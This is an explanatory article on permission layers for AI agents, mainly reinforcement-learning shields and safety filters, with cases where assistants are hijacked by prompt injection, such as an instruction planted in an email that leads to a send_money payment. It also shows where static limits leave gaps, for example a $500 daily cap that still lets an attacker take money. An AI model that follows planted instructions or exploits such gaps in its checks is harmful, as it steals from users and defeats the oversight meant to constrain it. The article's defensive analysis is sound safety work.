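# Can Safety Permissions Be Computed Independently of the Task an AI Agent Pursues?

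## What a permission layer is and what it would mean to ignore the task

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as steering a drone, sending an email or running a command on a server. A permission layer is a mechanism outside the agent that determines which of its proposed actions take effect. Engineers add such layers because they cannot verify the agent's own judgement. Trial-and-error training does not guarantee that a neural network will avoid a collision, and a language model may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. In either case, ordinary code between the agent and the world can stop the harmful action.

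Building a permission layer takes effort, so designers would like to do it only once. If they can compute the permissions without knowing the agent's task, the same layer will work for every task and can stay in place when developers retrain the agent. Whether they can do this depends on what they want the layer to achieve, and two examples suggest opposite answers.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in Communications of the ACM, uses the example of a drone that delivers packages among buildings in gusty wind. The safety rule, that the drone must not crash into a building, is the same for every delivery address. Engineers can leave the destination out of the model they use to compute the permissions, along with details such as the temperature, because these don't affect whether the drone can hit a building.

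The other example comes from Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a system for controlling AI assistants. Their assistant has a send_money tool, which a user wants it to use when asking it to "refund the person who sent me money last week". If the user asks only for a summary of the inbox, a payment is theft, perhaps caused by an instruction someone planted in one of the emails. The call may be identical in both cases. A fixed rule on payments would either leave the user open to theft during the summary or block the refund.

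### Notation

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent chooses an action a from a set A, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). A reward function R assigns a number to each step. Together, the states, actions, probabilities and rewards form a Markov decision process, or MDP. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. R alone specifies the task. A drone given a new delivery address has the same states, actions and wind as before, but a different reward. For an assistant built on a language model, the user's written request takes the place of an explicit R, and the actions are tool calls with arguments.

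A permission layer is then a function L that maps each state s to a set L(s) of allowed actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form and adds a rule that the agent's choice π(s) goes through unchanged if it lies in L(s), and otherwise an allowed action replaces it. Often the agent cannot see the full state. L can then take as input the set of states the agent might be in, as in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), or the history h of everything the agent has done and observed. Histories suit assistants best, because whether a payment is right may depend on what the assistant read two calls earlier.

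In reinforcement learning, a policy is the agent's way of acting, while in computer security it is the set of permissions that someone imposes on a program. The word is used in the security sense in "static policy", which means permissions written before anyone knows the task, and "task policy", which means permissions derived from one particular task.

A reference monitor is the component that checks each action against L. Security engineers have used the term since the early 1970s, and they require that no attacker can tamper with the monitor, that every access request passes through it, and that it is small enough to analyse completely. The monitor can work without knowing the task even when the permissions depend on it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a prototype with two functions. One takes the user's task and some trusted background information, such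 as the user's list of email addresses, and returns a policy. The other takes a proposed command and that policy and returns yes or no. This checking function is fixed code that does not take the user's task as input, but the prototype as a whole is as task-dependent as a permission layer can be.

Suppose designers compute L from a model of the environment and a failure set F, the states that must never occur. For a drone, they work backwards from crashes to find the states from which a crash can no longer be avoided. The layer is task-independent if this procedure returns the same L for every reward function R.

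This condition has two loopholes. The first is that L's input may contain the task, as when the state includes the drone's destination or the history begins with the user's request. Any task policy then counts as a function of the state. Task-independence therefore also requires that L allow the same actions in two states that differ only in the task. The second loophole is that F may itself depend on the task. "The drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" is formally a safety property, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, but no layer can enforce it without knowing the target.

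Four kinds of permission layer recur in research and products. A shield, which control engineers call a safety filter, blocks or replaces any action that could take the agent out of the safe set, the largest set of states from which it can always avoid F. A tool allowlist names the tools that an agent may call, and the monitor refuses all others. A capability system gives the agent unforgeable tokens, each naming a resource and granting the right to use it. The idea appears in the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A sandbox is a closed compartment in which the agent can run code with access only to chosen files, networks and credentials. *Back to the Future*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives a tightly controlled container as the typical case.

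### Safe, sufficient and tight

People who disagree about whether permissions can ignore the task often want different things from them. Three tests keep these apart.

- A layer is *safe* if no sequence of allowed actions leads into the failure set, whatever the environment does. Where chance makes that impossible, the requirement weakens to a small enough probability.
- It is *sufficient* for a task if the agent can complete the task in at least one legitimate way using only allowed actions.
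- It is *tight* for a task if every action it allows belongs to some legitimate way of completing that task.

Safety depends on F but not on R. Sufficiency does depend on the task, but a designer can satisfy it for many tasks at once by allowing more actions, since adding actions to L never makes a task impossible. This suggests that a designer who does not know the task should allow every safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls this minimum interference, which means that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. The paper's shields are designed for a performance criterion that is unknown in advance. For example, a car must stay in its lane and stop at red lights on every trip, while the learning algorithm handles the destination and the driver's preference for smooth driving. When the safety requirement is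 absolute, no safe layer does better on sufficiency than the most permissive one, because a delivery that is impossible under that layer is impossible under all the others.

The drone's rule can therefore be safe and sufficient without any knowledge of the address, provided a safe route there exists, but that route may be long. In one simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone all the way round a building, while shields that accepted a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps let it fly through a gap. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a stronger result, that an agent trained behind a filter it knows nothing about reaches the same long-run performance as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. This result covers only agents trained with the filter in place. It also measures performance against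 the best achievable within the constraints, so the agent may still lose performance to a detour that the constraints require. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) warns that a filter learned separately from the task may cause deadlocks where safety and the task conflict sharply. The drone, for instance, might keep proposing the same forbidden shortcut and get nowhere.

The drone's rule is not tight. It lets the drone hover outside a bedroom window or carry the package to the wrong house, because neither involves hitting a wall. That is acceptable to an operator who is worried only about collisions.

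With the assistant, the danger lies in the actions left over. A static cap of $500 a day on payments is safe if the named harm is "losing more than $500 in a day", and it is sufficient for most refunds. It still lets whoever writes the malicious email take up to $500 a day. The designer could name theft itself as the harm, but a payment is theft only relative to what the user asked for, so F would again depend on the task.

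No static layer can be both sufficient for the refund and tight for the inbox summary. Suppose a layer L does not take the request as input and is sufficient for the refund. Then L allows some sequence of calls that ends in a payment, such as reading the list of transactions and then calling send_money. Since L depends only on the calls and their results, it allows the same sequence when the user has asked for an inbox summary. The summary does not call for a payment, so L is not tight for it. The same argument applies to actions other than payments. A static layer can be sufficient and tight for two tasks only if the agent can do each task using only actions that the other also calls for.

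Knowing the task helps make permissions tighter, but does not guarantee that they are tight. An allowlist for the refund that contains only the transaction list and send_money still lets the assistant pay any amount to any account, and the right payee isn't known until the assistant reads the transactions. Tiffany and colleagues describe the ideal policy as one that allows every appropriate sequence of calls and rejects all others. They concede that no policy can do this in general, because whether a sequence is appropriate can depend on things like whether an email summarises a document faithfully.

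### Least privilege

Least privilege is the long-established name for tightness in computer security. It is the sixth of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protecting information. Programs and users should operate using "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", according to the original page, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university security course. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

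The principle of least privilege limits privileges to those necessary for a job, and without a job the smallest set is empty. A permission layer that meets the principle therefore depends on the task by definition, and better algorithms will not change that.

Applying least privilege to an agent's fixed role, such as "personal assistant", works for single-purpose software but not for a general-purpose agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phone app. The developer knows what the app does and can present a fixed list of permissions when the user installs it. Anyone can then inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. A general-purpose agent has no such developer and no such code, only a request in plain language. Its role is to do what the user asks, so the least set of privileges for that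 role always includes send_money, which satisfies the wording of the principle but gives up its protection.

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) lists as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable at deployment. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) want permissions to follow the agent's purpose and the user's current intent "rather than just being statically minimized". They also want engineers to be able to define and enforce maximum permission levels, which amounts to a ceiling, a static policy that no task policy may exceed. In their example, a research agent should not be able to modify financial accounts, whatever the user asks.

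Tightness matters even when a layer is safe against every harm on its list, because the list may be incomplete. A shield forbids what leads to the listed harms and allows everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this style of protection. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless someone has given a reason to grant it, because the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some objects. The list of harms may well be complete for a grid world with two kinds of crash, but it is almost certainly incomplete for an assistant with access to a person's email, files and bank account.

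### New tasks, new environments and retrained agents

A permission layer can be reusable across tasks, across environments or after the agent is retrained, and it may have one of these properties without the others. A new task changes R, a new environment changes the states, the available actions or the probabilities P, and retraining changes π.

The drone's shield depends on the environment and the failure set. It remains valid when the drone is given a new address or its network is retrained, because it constrains every action regardless of which network produced it. Alshiekh and colleagues accordingly describe their guarantees as largely agnostic to the learning algorithm. But if a crane went up last week and the environment model still marks its location as harmless, the shield gives no protection there until engineers correct the model and recompute the permissions.

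An assistant's task policy expires when the task ends. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells a browser agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent needs write access to the comment box for the first request but does not need it for the second. Wiping the agent's memory and deriving new permissions is secure, but it discards what the agent has learned. Retraining the agent does not threaten the policy itself. Tiffany and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite the agent's weights and make it propose any call, and their monitor still enforces the policy. They do assume that the tools behave as documented, so a silent change to send_money could defeat the policy.

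Instructions inside the agent are the least reliable when the model is retrained. A developer might add "Never refund more than the order total" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's request. Google warns in a guide to its agent-building toolkit that prompt injection can bypass such a rule and that the rule's effect can vary unpredictably across model updates. The rule ignores the task and takes almost no effort to write, but it is not a permission layer because it acts only through the model's behaviour.

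## Shields computed from a model of the environment

Engineers compute a shield before the agent starts work, using the failure set F and a model of the environment but not the reward function R. The model lists the states that could follow each action in each state.

In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, which the controller can't influence. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The task is to keep the water warm with as little energy as possible, but nobody knows beforehand how energy use depends on the water level. The shield is the same whatever that relationship turns out to be. It blocks the controller from opening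 the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres could flow in while none flowed out.

The three-second rule concerns the recent past as well as the present water level. Engineers handle such rules by adding a small memory to the state, in this case a count of the seconds since the valve last moved. "The valve moved too soon" then becomes a state that can go into F. With this memory, the tank problem has 602 states, and the computer found a shield in less than a second.

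The model can be much coarser than the real environment. Alshiekh and colleagues require only that it include everything the real environment can do. The shield forbids some actions needlessly if the model also includes things that never happen, but the safety guarantee no longer holds if the model omits something that does happen.

The drone's 30-minute deadline openly put part of the task into F, but a designer can also do this without noticing. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent that plays the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine picks up divers. One rule made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and another forbade it to surface while it had enough oxygen and no divers on board. The second rule depends on the task, because surfacing without divers is a mistake only if the mission is to collect them, whereas running out of oxygen is a disaster on any mission.

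### Working backwards from failure

A shield has to forbid actions that make F unavoidable later, as well as those that lead straight into it. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, while nothing has yet gone wrong. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which nobody can avoid a catastrophe.

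The computation therefore starts at the failure set and works backwards. It keeps a set D of dangerous states, which at first contains only F. On each pass it looks for states in which every action open to the agent has at least one possible outcome in D, and it adds those states to D. It stops when a pass adds nothing. In symbols:

D₀ = F

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : for every action a there is a state s′ in Dₖ with P(s, a, s′) > 0}

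The states outside the final D form the safe set. The shield's permissions L(s) are the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the safe set. Game theorists call D an attractor because the environment, playing as an opponent, can force the agent from any state in D into failure. This procedure produces what *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls the "most permissive shield", which allows the largest set of actions in every state.

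A small example shows the whole calculation. Six cells, numbered 0 to 5, lie in a line, and the agent fails if it reaches cell 5. At each step the agent moves left, stays or moves right. Wind may then push it one cell towards cell 5, or up to two cells if it started the step in cell 4. Moving left in cell 0 leaves the agent where it is.

On the first pass, D contains only cell 5. From cell 4, moving left takes the agent to cell 3, but a strong gust can carry it on to 5. Staying and moving right can also end in 5, so cell 4 is dangerous and joins D. On the second pass, the algorithm looks for cells where every action could end in 4 or 5. Cell 3 doesn't qualify, because moving left ends in 2 or 3. Nothing else qualifies either, so the algorithm stops. The safe set is cells 0 to 3, with these permissions:

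| Cell | Left can end in | Stay can end in | Right can end in | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | left, stay, right |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | left, stay, right |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | left, stay |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 | left |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 5 | none |

The table would be the same if the wind blew at every other step or once a year, because the calculation asks only which outcomes are possible. (Shields that tolerate a small risk do need the probabilities.)

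If the agent's task gives it a point for every step that ends in cell 0, and the wind blows on one step in ten, its best policy is to move left every time. The shield never interferes with this policy, which earns a point on nine steps in ten.

Suppose instead that the points are in cell 3. The table is unchanged, so the agent's best strategy is to wait in cell 2 until a gust carries it to cell 3, and then move left as the table requires. This earns a point on one step in ten. Without a shield, it could stay in cell 3 and collect a point on every step until a gust pushed it into cell 4. With the shield, the agent therefore loses most of its reward, though no other layer with the same absolute guarantee would let it earn more.

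If the points are only in cell 4, no safe policy can earn any, because no permitted action leads there. A better algorithm can't change this, so whoever set the task has to drop it or accept some risk of failure.

The model could also come to depend on this last task. Programmers often end a training episode when the agent reaches its goal. If the model also ends when the agent reaches cell 4, then cell 4 no longer counts as dangerous, because nothing can happen afterward. The table would then let the agent stay in cell 3 and move right from cell 2. Outside the simulator, the wind keeps blowing after the agent arrives. A model meant to serve every task therefore has to cover what happens after the task is done.

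*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the time needed to compute a shield grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but models get large quickly. Ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion states. According to the survey, the best current methods can handle billions of states, and real applications may need far more. The practical reason for leaving the temperature and the delivery address out of the drone's model is to limit the number of states.

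### Blocking a choice or replacing it

In the 1980s, control theorists studied the use of a separate component to disable some of a controller's actions, which they called supervisory control. Computer scientists later built shields for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning and described two places to put one.

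A preemptive shield gives the agent the list L(s) before each choice, and the agent picks from it. In cell 2 of the example, the agent would see only "left" and "stay". The learning algorithm has to be able to accept such a list, and several popular algorithms now have versions that do.

A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses and replaces only forbidden actions, so "right" in cell 3 becomes "left". It works with any learning algorithm, and also with an agent already trained without the shield. When several safe actions are available, the shield needs a rule for choosing the replacement. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. Under the last option, the replacement depends on the task, but the set of permitted actions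 does not.

If the agent proposes "right" and the shield executes "left", the trainer must also decide what reward to assign to "right". Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The trainer can punish the proposal, so that the agent learns to avoid it, or give it whatever reward "left" earned. The second option gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and even punishment doesn't guarantee that it will stop. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training under either scheme.

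Pranger and Könighofer's software illustrates the separation between shield and task. The user supplies a model and a one-line safety query, such as one for the lowest achievable probability of ever ending up in lava in one of their grid worlds. The software computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training begins, and stores the results. A chosen risk threshold then determines which actions are permitted. The reward is used only later, when an ordinary learning algorithm trains with the shield in place. The software has to list every state explicitly, which restricts it to small problems.

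### Why the agent can still learn the best safe policy

The optimality result in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, holds for every reward function, provided the shield is the most permissive one.

They start from the safe set and define the safe actions in a state s as those whose possible outcomes all lie in the safe set. This is the L(s) of the table above. A perfect filter is then a function φ that takes the state and the agent's proposal a and returns the action to execute. It must satisfy two conditions:

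- φ(s, a) is in L(s) for every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in L(s).

The filtered decision process is the environment with this filter built in. When the agent proposes action a in state s, it gets the next state and reward that φ(s, a) would produce. In cell 3, for example, proposing "right" has the same effect as proposing "left".

In their theorem, Oh and colleagues make three claims about this process. One is that training is safe, however bad the agent's proposals are. The agent starts in the safe set, and each executed action keeps it there, so it never leaves.

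The theorem also covers convergence. Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually settle on a solution in any ordinary decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards. Adding a filter that never changes produces another such process, so the proof still applies, provided its usual conditions are met, such as the agent exploring enough. Alshiekh and colleagues had already made this argument for their shields.

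The claim about optimality goes further. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best safe policy in the real environment. The proof uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the most the agent can get by choosing one action now and acting optimally afterwards. In the filtered process the equation is

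V(s) = max over all a in A of { R(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a), E is the expected value and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. For an ideal agent that knows the constraints and considers only safe actions, the equation is

V(s) = max over a in L(s) of { R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

As the proposal a ranges over A, the executed action φ(s, a) ranges over exactly L(s), because the filter executes only actions in L(s) and leaves every safe action unchanged. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same options, so they are the same equation. Because γ is below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best achievable value is the same in both cases.

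This argument doesn't depend on R, so the result holds for every task. The theorem also holds for the agent whose points are all in cell 4, but it doesn't help there because the best safe value is zero.

The guarantee depends on the dynamics and the failure set staying as they were when engineers computed the filter. For safety alone, it is enough that no new outcomes become possible. In the line of cells, the table would remain valid if gusts became more frequent, but not if they could carry the agent two cells from cell 3.

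The agent must also start inside the safe set, since it has no safe action in cell 4. The same filter must run in training and deployment, because the agent may have learned to propose "right" in cell 3 without penalty. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to compete behind safety filters, describes using the same filter in both as critical for another reason. The agent learns strategies that seldom trigger the filter, and these fit only the filter it trained with.

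Finally, the filter must use the largest safe set for the claim about optimality to hold. A filter built on a smaller safe set still keeps the agent safe, and training with it still converges, but the maximum in the first equation then covers fewer actions than the maximum in the second.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe learning methods. They used a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point inside a walled square and must not touch the walls or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle and must not cross the walls.

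The exact backward computation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the car observes 72 numbers at each step in Goal and 40 in Circle. The researchers instead trained neural networks to estimate how safe a situation is and to act as a fallback driver that avoids collisions. From these they built two filters. The value-based filter hands control to the fallback driver when the safety estimate is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback driver, and allows the action only if the car comes practically to a halt without an accident. A car that has stopped stays safe, so if the simulator is accurate, errors in the networks cannot make this filter allow an unsafe action.

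They compared the filters with two methods that don't use one. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) tries to keep expected violations within a set limit. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard learning algorithm, and in this comparison a violation ended the episode and cut off further reward. They ran each method with five random seeds.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task during training. The value-based filter had some, though fewer than CPO or SAC. In Goal, both filtered agents had final returns similar to SAC's. CPO did much worse within the allotted 100,000 steps and caught up only when it trained for longer. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned clearly higher returns than all the others and learned faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because high speed near a wall leads to many crashes, and the filter lets the agent learn without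 them.

These results are consistent with the theorem but don't directly test its claim about optimality, because the best safe return in these tasks is unknown and the comparison is only with other learned agents. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense, either. For example, the rollout-based filter rejects a safe action if the fallback driver needs more than 100 steps to stop.

The experiments provide even less evidence about reusing a shield. Goal has pillars and Circle doesn't, so the researchers defined failure separately for each task, and they never moved a filter from one task to the other. For each task, they also tried several safety thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one that gave the highest return with the fewest violations, which was 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle. Choosing a threshold partly by return lets the reward influence the permissions, so by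 a strict standard this filter was not task-independent. *CrossSafe* (2026) tested reuse more directly by applying one learned filter for robot arms to several tasks. Across five tasks, one arm's average collision rate fell from 75.2% to 42.5%, a real improvement but far from a guarantee of safety.

### What a shield costs

Shields sometimes make agents worse at their tasks, as many researchers expect. The loss can come from the safety requirement itself rather than the shield, as it does for the agent whose goal is to stay in cell 3, but other losses are avoidable.

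A cautious shield can cause an avoidable loss. Suppose engineers add a safety margin by treating cell 3 as off limits too. The new table permits only "left" in cell 2, "left" and "stay" in cell 1, and everything in cell 0. This shield is safe, and the agent that collects points in cell 0 loses nothing. But the agent that collects points in cell 3 now gets none, whereas the most permissive shield let it collect them on one step in ten. So a safety margin that is harmless for one task can make another impossible, and engineers who don't know the task can't tell which will happen.

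Shields for machines with continuous movements are also usually cautious. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) observes that engineers commonly replace the true set of safe actions with a simpler shape that fits inside it, to make computation easier. The theorem's guarantee of optimality doesn't cover such shields. The loss in performance may be small, but someone has to measure it for each task.

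Adding a shield only after training also lowers performance. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) taught a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight whose outermost parts lay slightly outside the permitted area. The highest possible return was 250. An agent trained without the safety filter scored 222 when it flew without it and 200 when it flew with it, because the drone kept heading for the forbidden edges and the filter kept pulling it back. An agent trained with the filter, and penalized for every correction, scored 214.

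On a real drone with the filter on, the corresponding scores were 264 out of a possible 375 for ordinary training and 316 for training behind the filter. An agent that trained without the filter but lost points for breaking the limits reached 312. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from training the agent with feedback about the limits, whether through the filter or through a penalty.

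All these figures concern an agent's final performance, not how fast it learns. The optimality theorem doesn't address learning speed either.

A shield can speed up learning because the agent wastes no time on crashes. In one demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent delivers packages with a drone, and the shield assumes that a second drone is trying to hit the first. The unshielded agent eventually learned to dodge and earned a similar reward, but the shielded agent reached that reward in a fraction of the time and never collided. Pranger and Könighofer found a larger difference in a grid world with a patrolling adversary, where the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture and its reward stayed low throughout training.

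The gain is larger when measured in training steps than in computing time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that agents trained with the filter reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that ordinary training needed. But the filter solves an optimisation problem at every step, which made each simulated step about five times slower, so the agents reached that level in about half the time. To reach a fixed return of 200, the filtered agent needed 2.5 times fewer steps but took about twice as long. Steps matter more than computing time when the agent trains on a real machine or in a slow simulator. In the more detailed simulator that the researchers used to prepare for the real flights, the filter added only about 15% to the time per step.

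Shields can also slow learning. Markgraf and colleagues analyse filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Imagine a robot that may steer at most 20 degrees to the right and would do best at 10. If it proposes 30 degrees or 80 degrees, the filter executes 20 both times, and the reward is the same. Many learning algorithms improve a policy by estimating whether a slightly different action would have been better. Between 30 and 80 degrees they find no difference, so the algorithm gets no signal to steer back towards 10. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They prove that it leaves the best achievable value unchanged, whether the trainer treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the agent. However, it can still prevent an algorithm from reaching that value.

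The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the executed one. The robot then loses more reward at 80 degrees than at 30, so it has a reason to turn back. Markgraf and colleagues tried this on four problems. With one standard algorithm, the penalty clearly improved the results for balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly improved them for managing a building's energy use. It made the results slightly worse in the fourth problem, finding the shortest way round obstacles. The best route there runs along the edge of what is safe, and a penalty for corrections tends to push the agent away from that edge. Similarly, in Alshiekh and colleagues' earlier grid world with a moving opponent, agents penalized for unsafe proposals settled on a longer path than necessary. The agent that found the best path was not penalized,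 and it gave the shield three ranked actions to choose from.

*FAITH* (2026) avoids the trade-off by adding no safety term to the task reward and relying on the agent to adapt to the filter's interventions during training. Whether to use a penalty, and how large to make it, thus depends on the task. But the penalty changes only the agent's training reward, so engineers can adjust it for each new task without changing the shield.

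## Safety requirements that no single permission table can capture

The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues covers every task because, for the requirement "never enter the failure set", one shield permits everything that any other safe shield permits. Some requirements have no such shield. The designer then has to choose among several shields, none of which permits everything the others do. Which one reduces the agent's reward least depends on its reward function, so the best choice of permissions depends on the task.

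### Merging two acceptable layers

A layer is acceptable if every agent that obeys it meets the requirement. The designer can merge two acceptable layers into one that permits any action either of them permits. If the merged layer is always acceptable, the designer can merge all the acceptable layers into one, which is the most permissive acceptable layer. If merging some pair produces an unacceptable layer, no acceptable layer permits every action that either layer in the pair permits, so there is no most permissive acceptable layer.

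The line of six cells with the wind passes this test. One safe layer permits only "left" in cells 0 to 3. Another permits only "stay" in cells 0 to 2 and "left" in cell 3. Under the merged layer the agent can switch between them as it likes. Whichever action it takes, it lands in a cell from which the layer that permitted the action could have kept it safe forever, so it never leaves the safe set. What the agent did earlier makes no difference. (A layer's permissions count here only in states it lets the agent reach. A careless entry for a state it never visits could otherwise spoil the merger.)

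Ramadge and Wonham give the general version of this argument in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). They describe a system by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor can disable some events, such as a machine taking a new part, but not others, such as a breakdown. They call a set of sequences controllable if no event beyond the supervisor's control can lead out of it. Any union of controllable sets is controllable, so every set of permitted sequences contains a unique largest controllable one, which they call the minimally restrictive solution.

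Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The rooms are connected by one-way doors, each for only one of the animals, and a supervisor can shut every door but one. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. The computation gives them the greatest freedom compatible with these rules. At the start, either animal may leave its room. Once the cat has left, the supervisor locks the mouse in and the cat can roam the other rooms. The calculation uses no information about where either animal is going.

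Ramadge and Wonham warn that having an optimal solution of this kind is "far from being an invariable property" of such problems. Checking the mergers of pairs is enough when there are finitely many layers, as with tables over a finite set of states and actions. There can be infinitely many layers with memory, and then the merger of every collection has to be acceptable.

### A limit on total risk

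Suppose an agent passes through two states, S0 and then S1. In each it can choose action A, which carries no risk, or action B, which is faster but ends in failure 6% of the time. The agent's total risk must not exceed 10%.

A table that permits B in either S0 or S1, but only A in the other state, is acceptable because the risk is at most 6%. Merging the two such tables permits B in both states, and an agent that uses both permissions fails with probability 1 − 0.94² = 11.64%.

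A layer with memory does better because it can count the uses of B and permit one, in whichever state the agent prefers. But it still refuses some acceptable agents. For example, an agent might toss a fair coin at the start, take B twice on heads and never take it on tails. Its total risk is half of 11.64%, or 5.82%, but on heads the counter blocks the second B. The counter records only actions, so it can't distinguish this agent on heads from one that always takes B twice.

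| What the agent does | Total risk | Within 10%? | Table permitting B in both states | Counter permitting one B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B once | 6% | yes | permits | permits |
| B twice | 11.64% | no | permits | refuses the second B |
| B twice or never, by coin toss | 5.82% | yes | permits | refuses the second B |

In other cases, no single safe layer permits everything that the other safe layers permit, even if layers can have memory. Suppose a drone's total crash risk must not exceed 10%. The drone is equally likely to meet a north wind or a south wind, and in either wind it can take a shortcut that has a 20% chance of a crash. One layer permits the shortcut only in a north wind and another permits it only in a south wind, so each allows a total risk of 10%. A layer that permitted the shortcut in both winds would allow a risk of 20%. Remembering everything that has happened on the current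 flight doesn't help, because the total also includes the risk the layer would have allowed in the opposite wind.

Which of the two layers is better depends on where the shortcut is worth more. Researchers usually write such problems as constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping a second total, the expected cost, within a budget b:

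maximise E[Σ R] subject to E[Σ C] ≤ b

Here C is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise, and b is 0.1. A standard method maximises E[Σ R − λ Σ C], where λ is a penalty for failure set just high enough to keep the agent within the limit b. The λ needed to do this depends on R.

In the example with two states, let B earn 1 point in S0 and 5 points in S1. The best policy within the limit takes B whenever it reaches S1, and takes it in S0 with probability 0.71. One use of B uses up 6 of the 10 percentage points allowed, and a second would add 5.64. Only 4 are left, so the probability in S0 is 4/5.64, or 0.71. Swapping the rewards swaps the probabilities. Under an absolute safety requirement, the permissions in S0 can be settled without looking at S1, but under a shared limit, each use of B in one state leaves less room for it in the other, and only the reward determines which use is worth more.

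*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a similar case, with a limit of 0.1 over four steps and an action B that the agent can afford once. The article considers whether a shield should permit B in the second state, and sets out three designs:

- Permit B, because an agent that takes only A from then on can still meet the limit. An agent that takes B at every step then exceeds it.
- Permit B only if the agent did not take it before. This keeps to the limit, but such layers tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they hold past risks against the agent even when nothing went wrong.
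- Never permit B. That works in this example, but in general it can leave the agent with no permitted action at all, even where safe policies exist.

The article adopts the first design, which leads to its threshold rule for probabilistic shields. The rule permits an action if the lowest achievable probability of reaching a failure state within h steps afterwards is at most ε. The horizon h has to be finite, because over unlimited time even a tiny recurring risk becomes a near certainty. The rule needs no reward function and no memory. But it bounds only the risk of one action followed by the most careful behaviour possible. If ε is 10% and B carries a 6% risk, the shield permits B every time, and an agent that takes it at four successive steps fails with probability 21.9%. The drone simulation with limits of 3% and 5% used this rule, so those limits did not cap the risk of a whole delivery.

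<br>

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses a relative threshold instead. Let v(a) be the lowest achievable probability of failure after action a, and let v* be the value for the safest available action. The shield permits a if δ · v(a) ≤ v*, where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a permitted action. But if a risk-free action exists, v* is zero and the shield blocks every action with any risk, including B in the example above.

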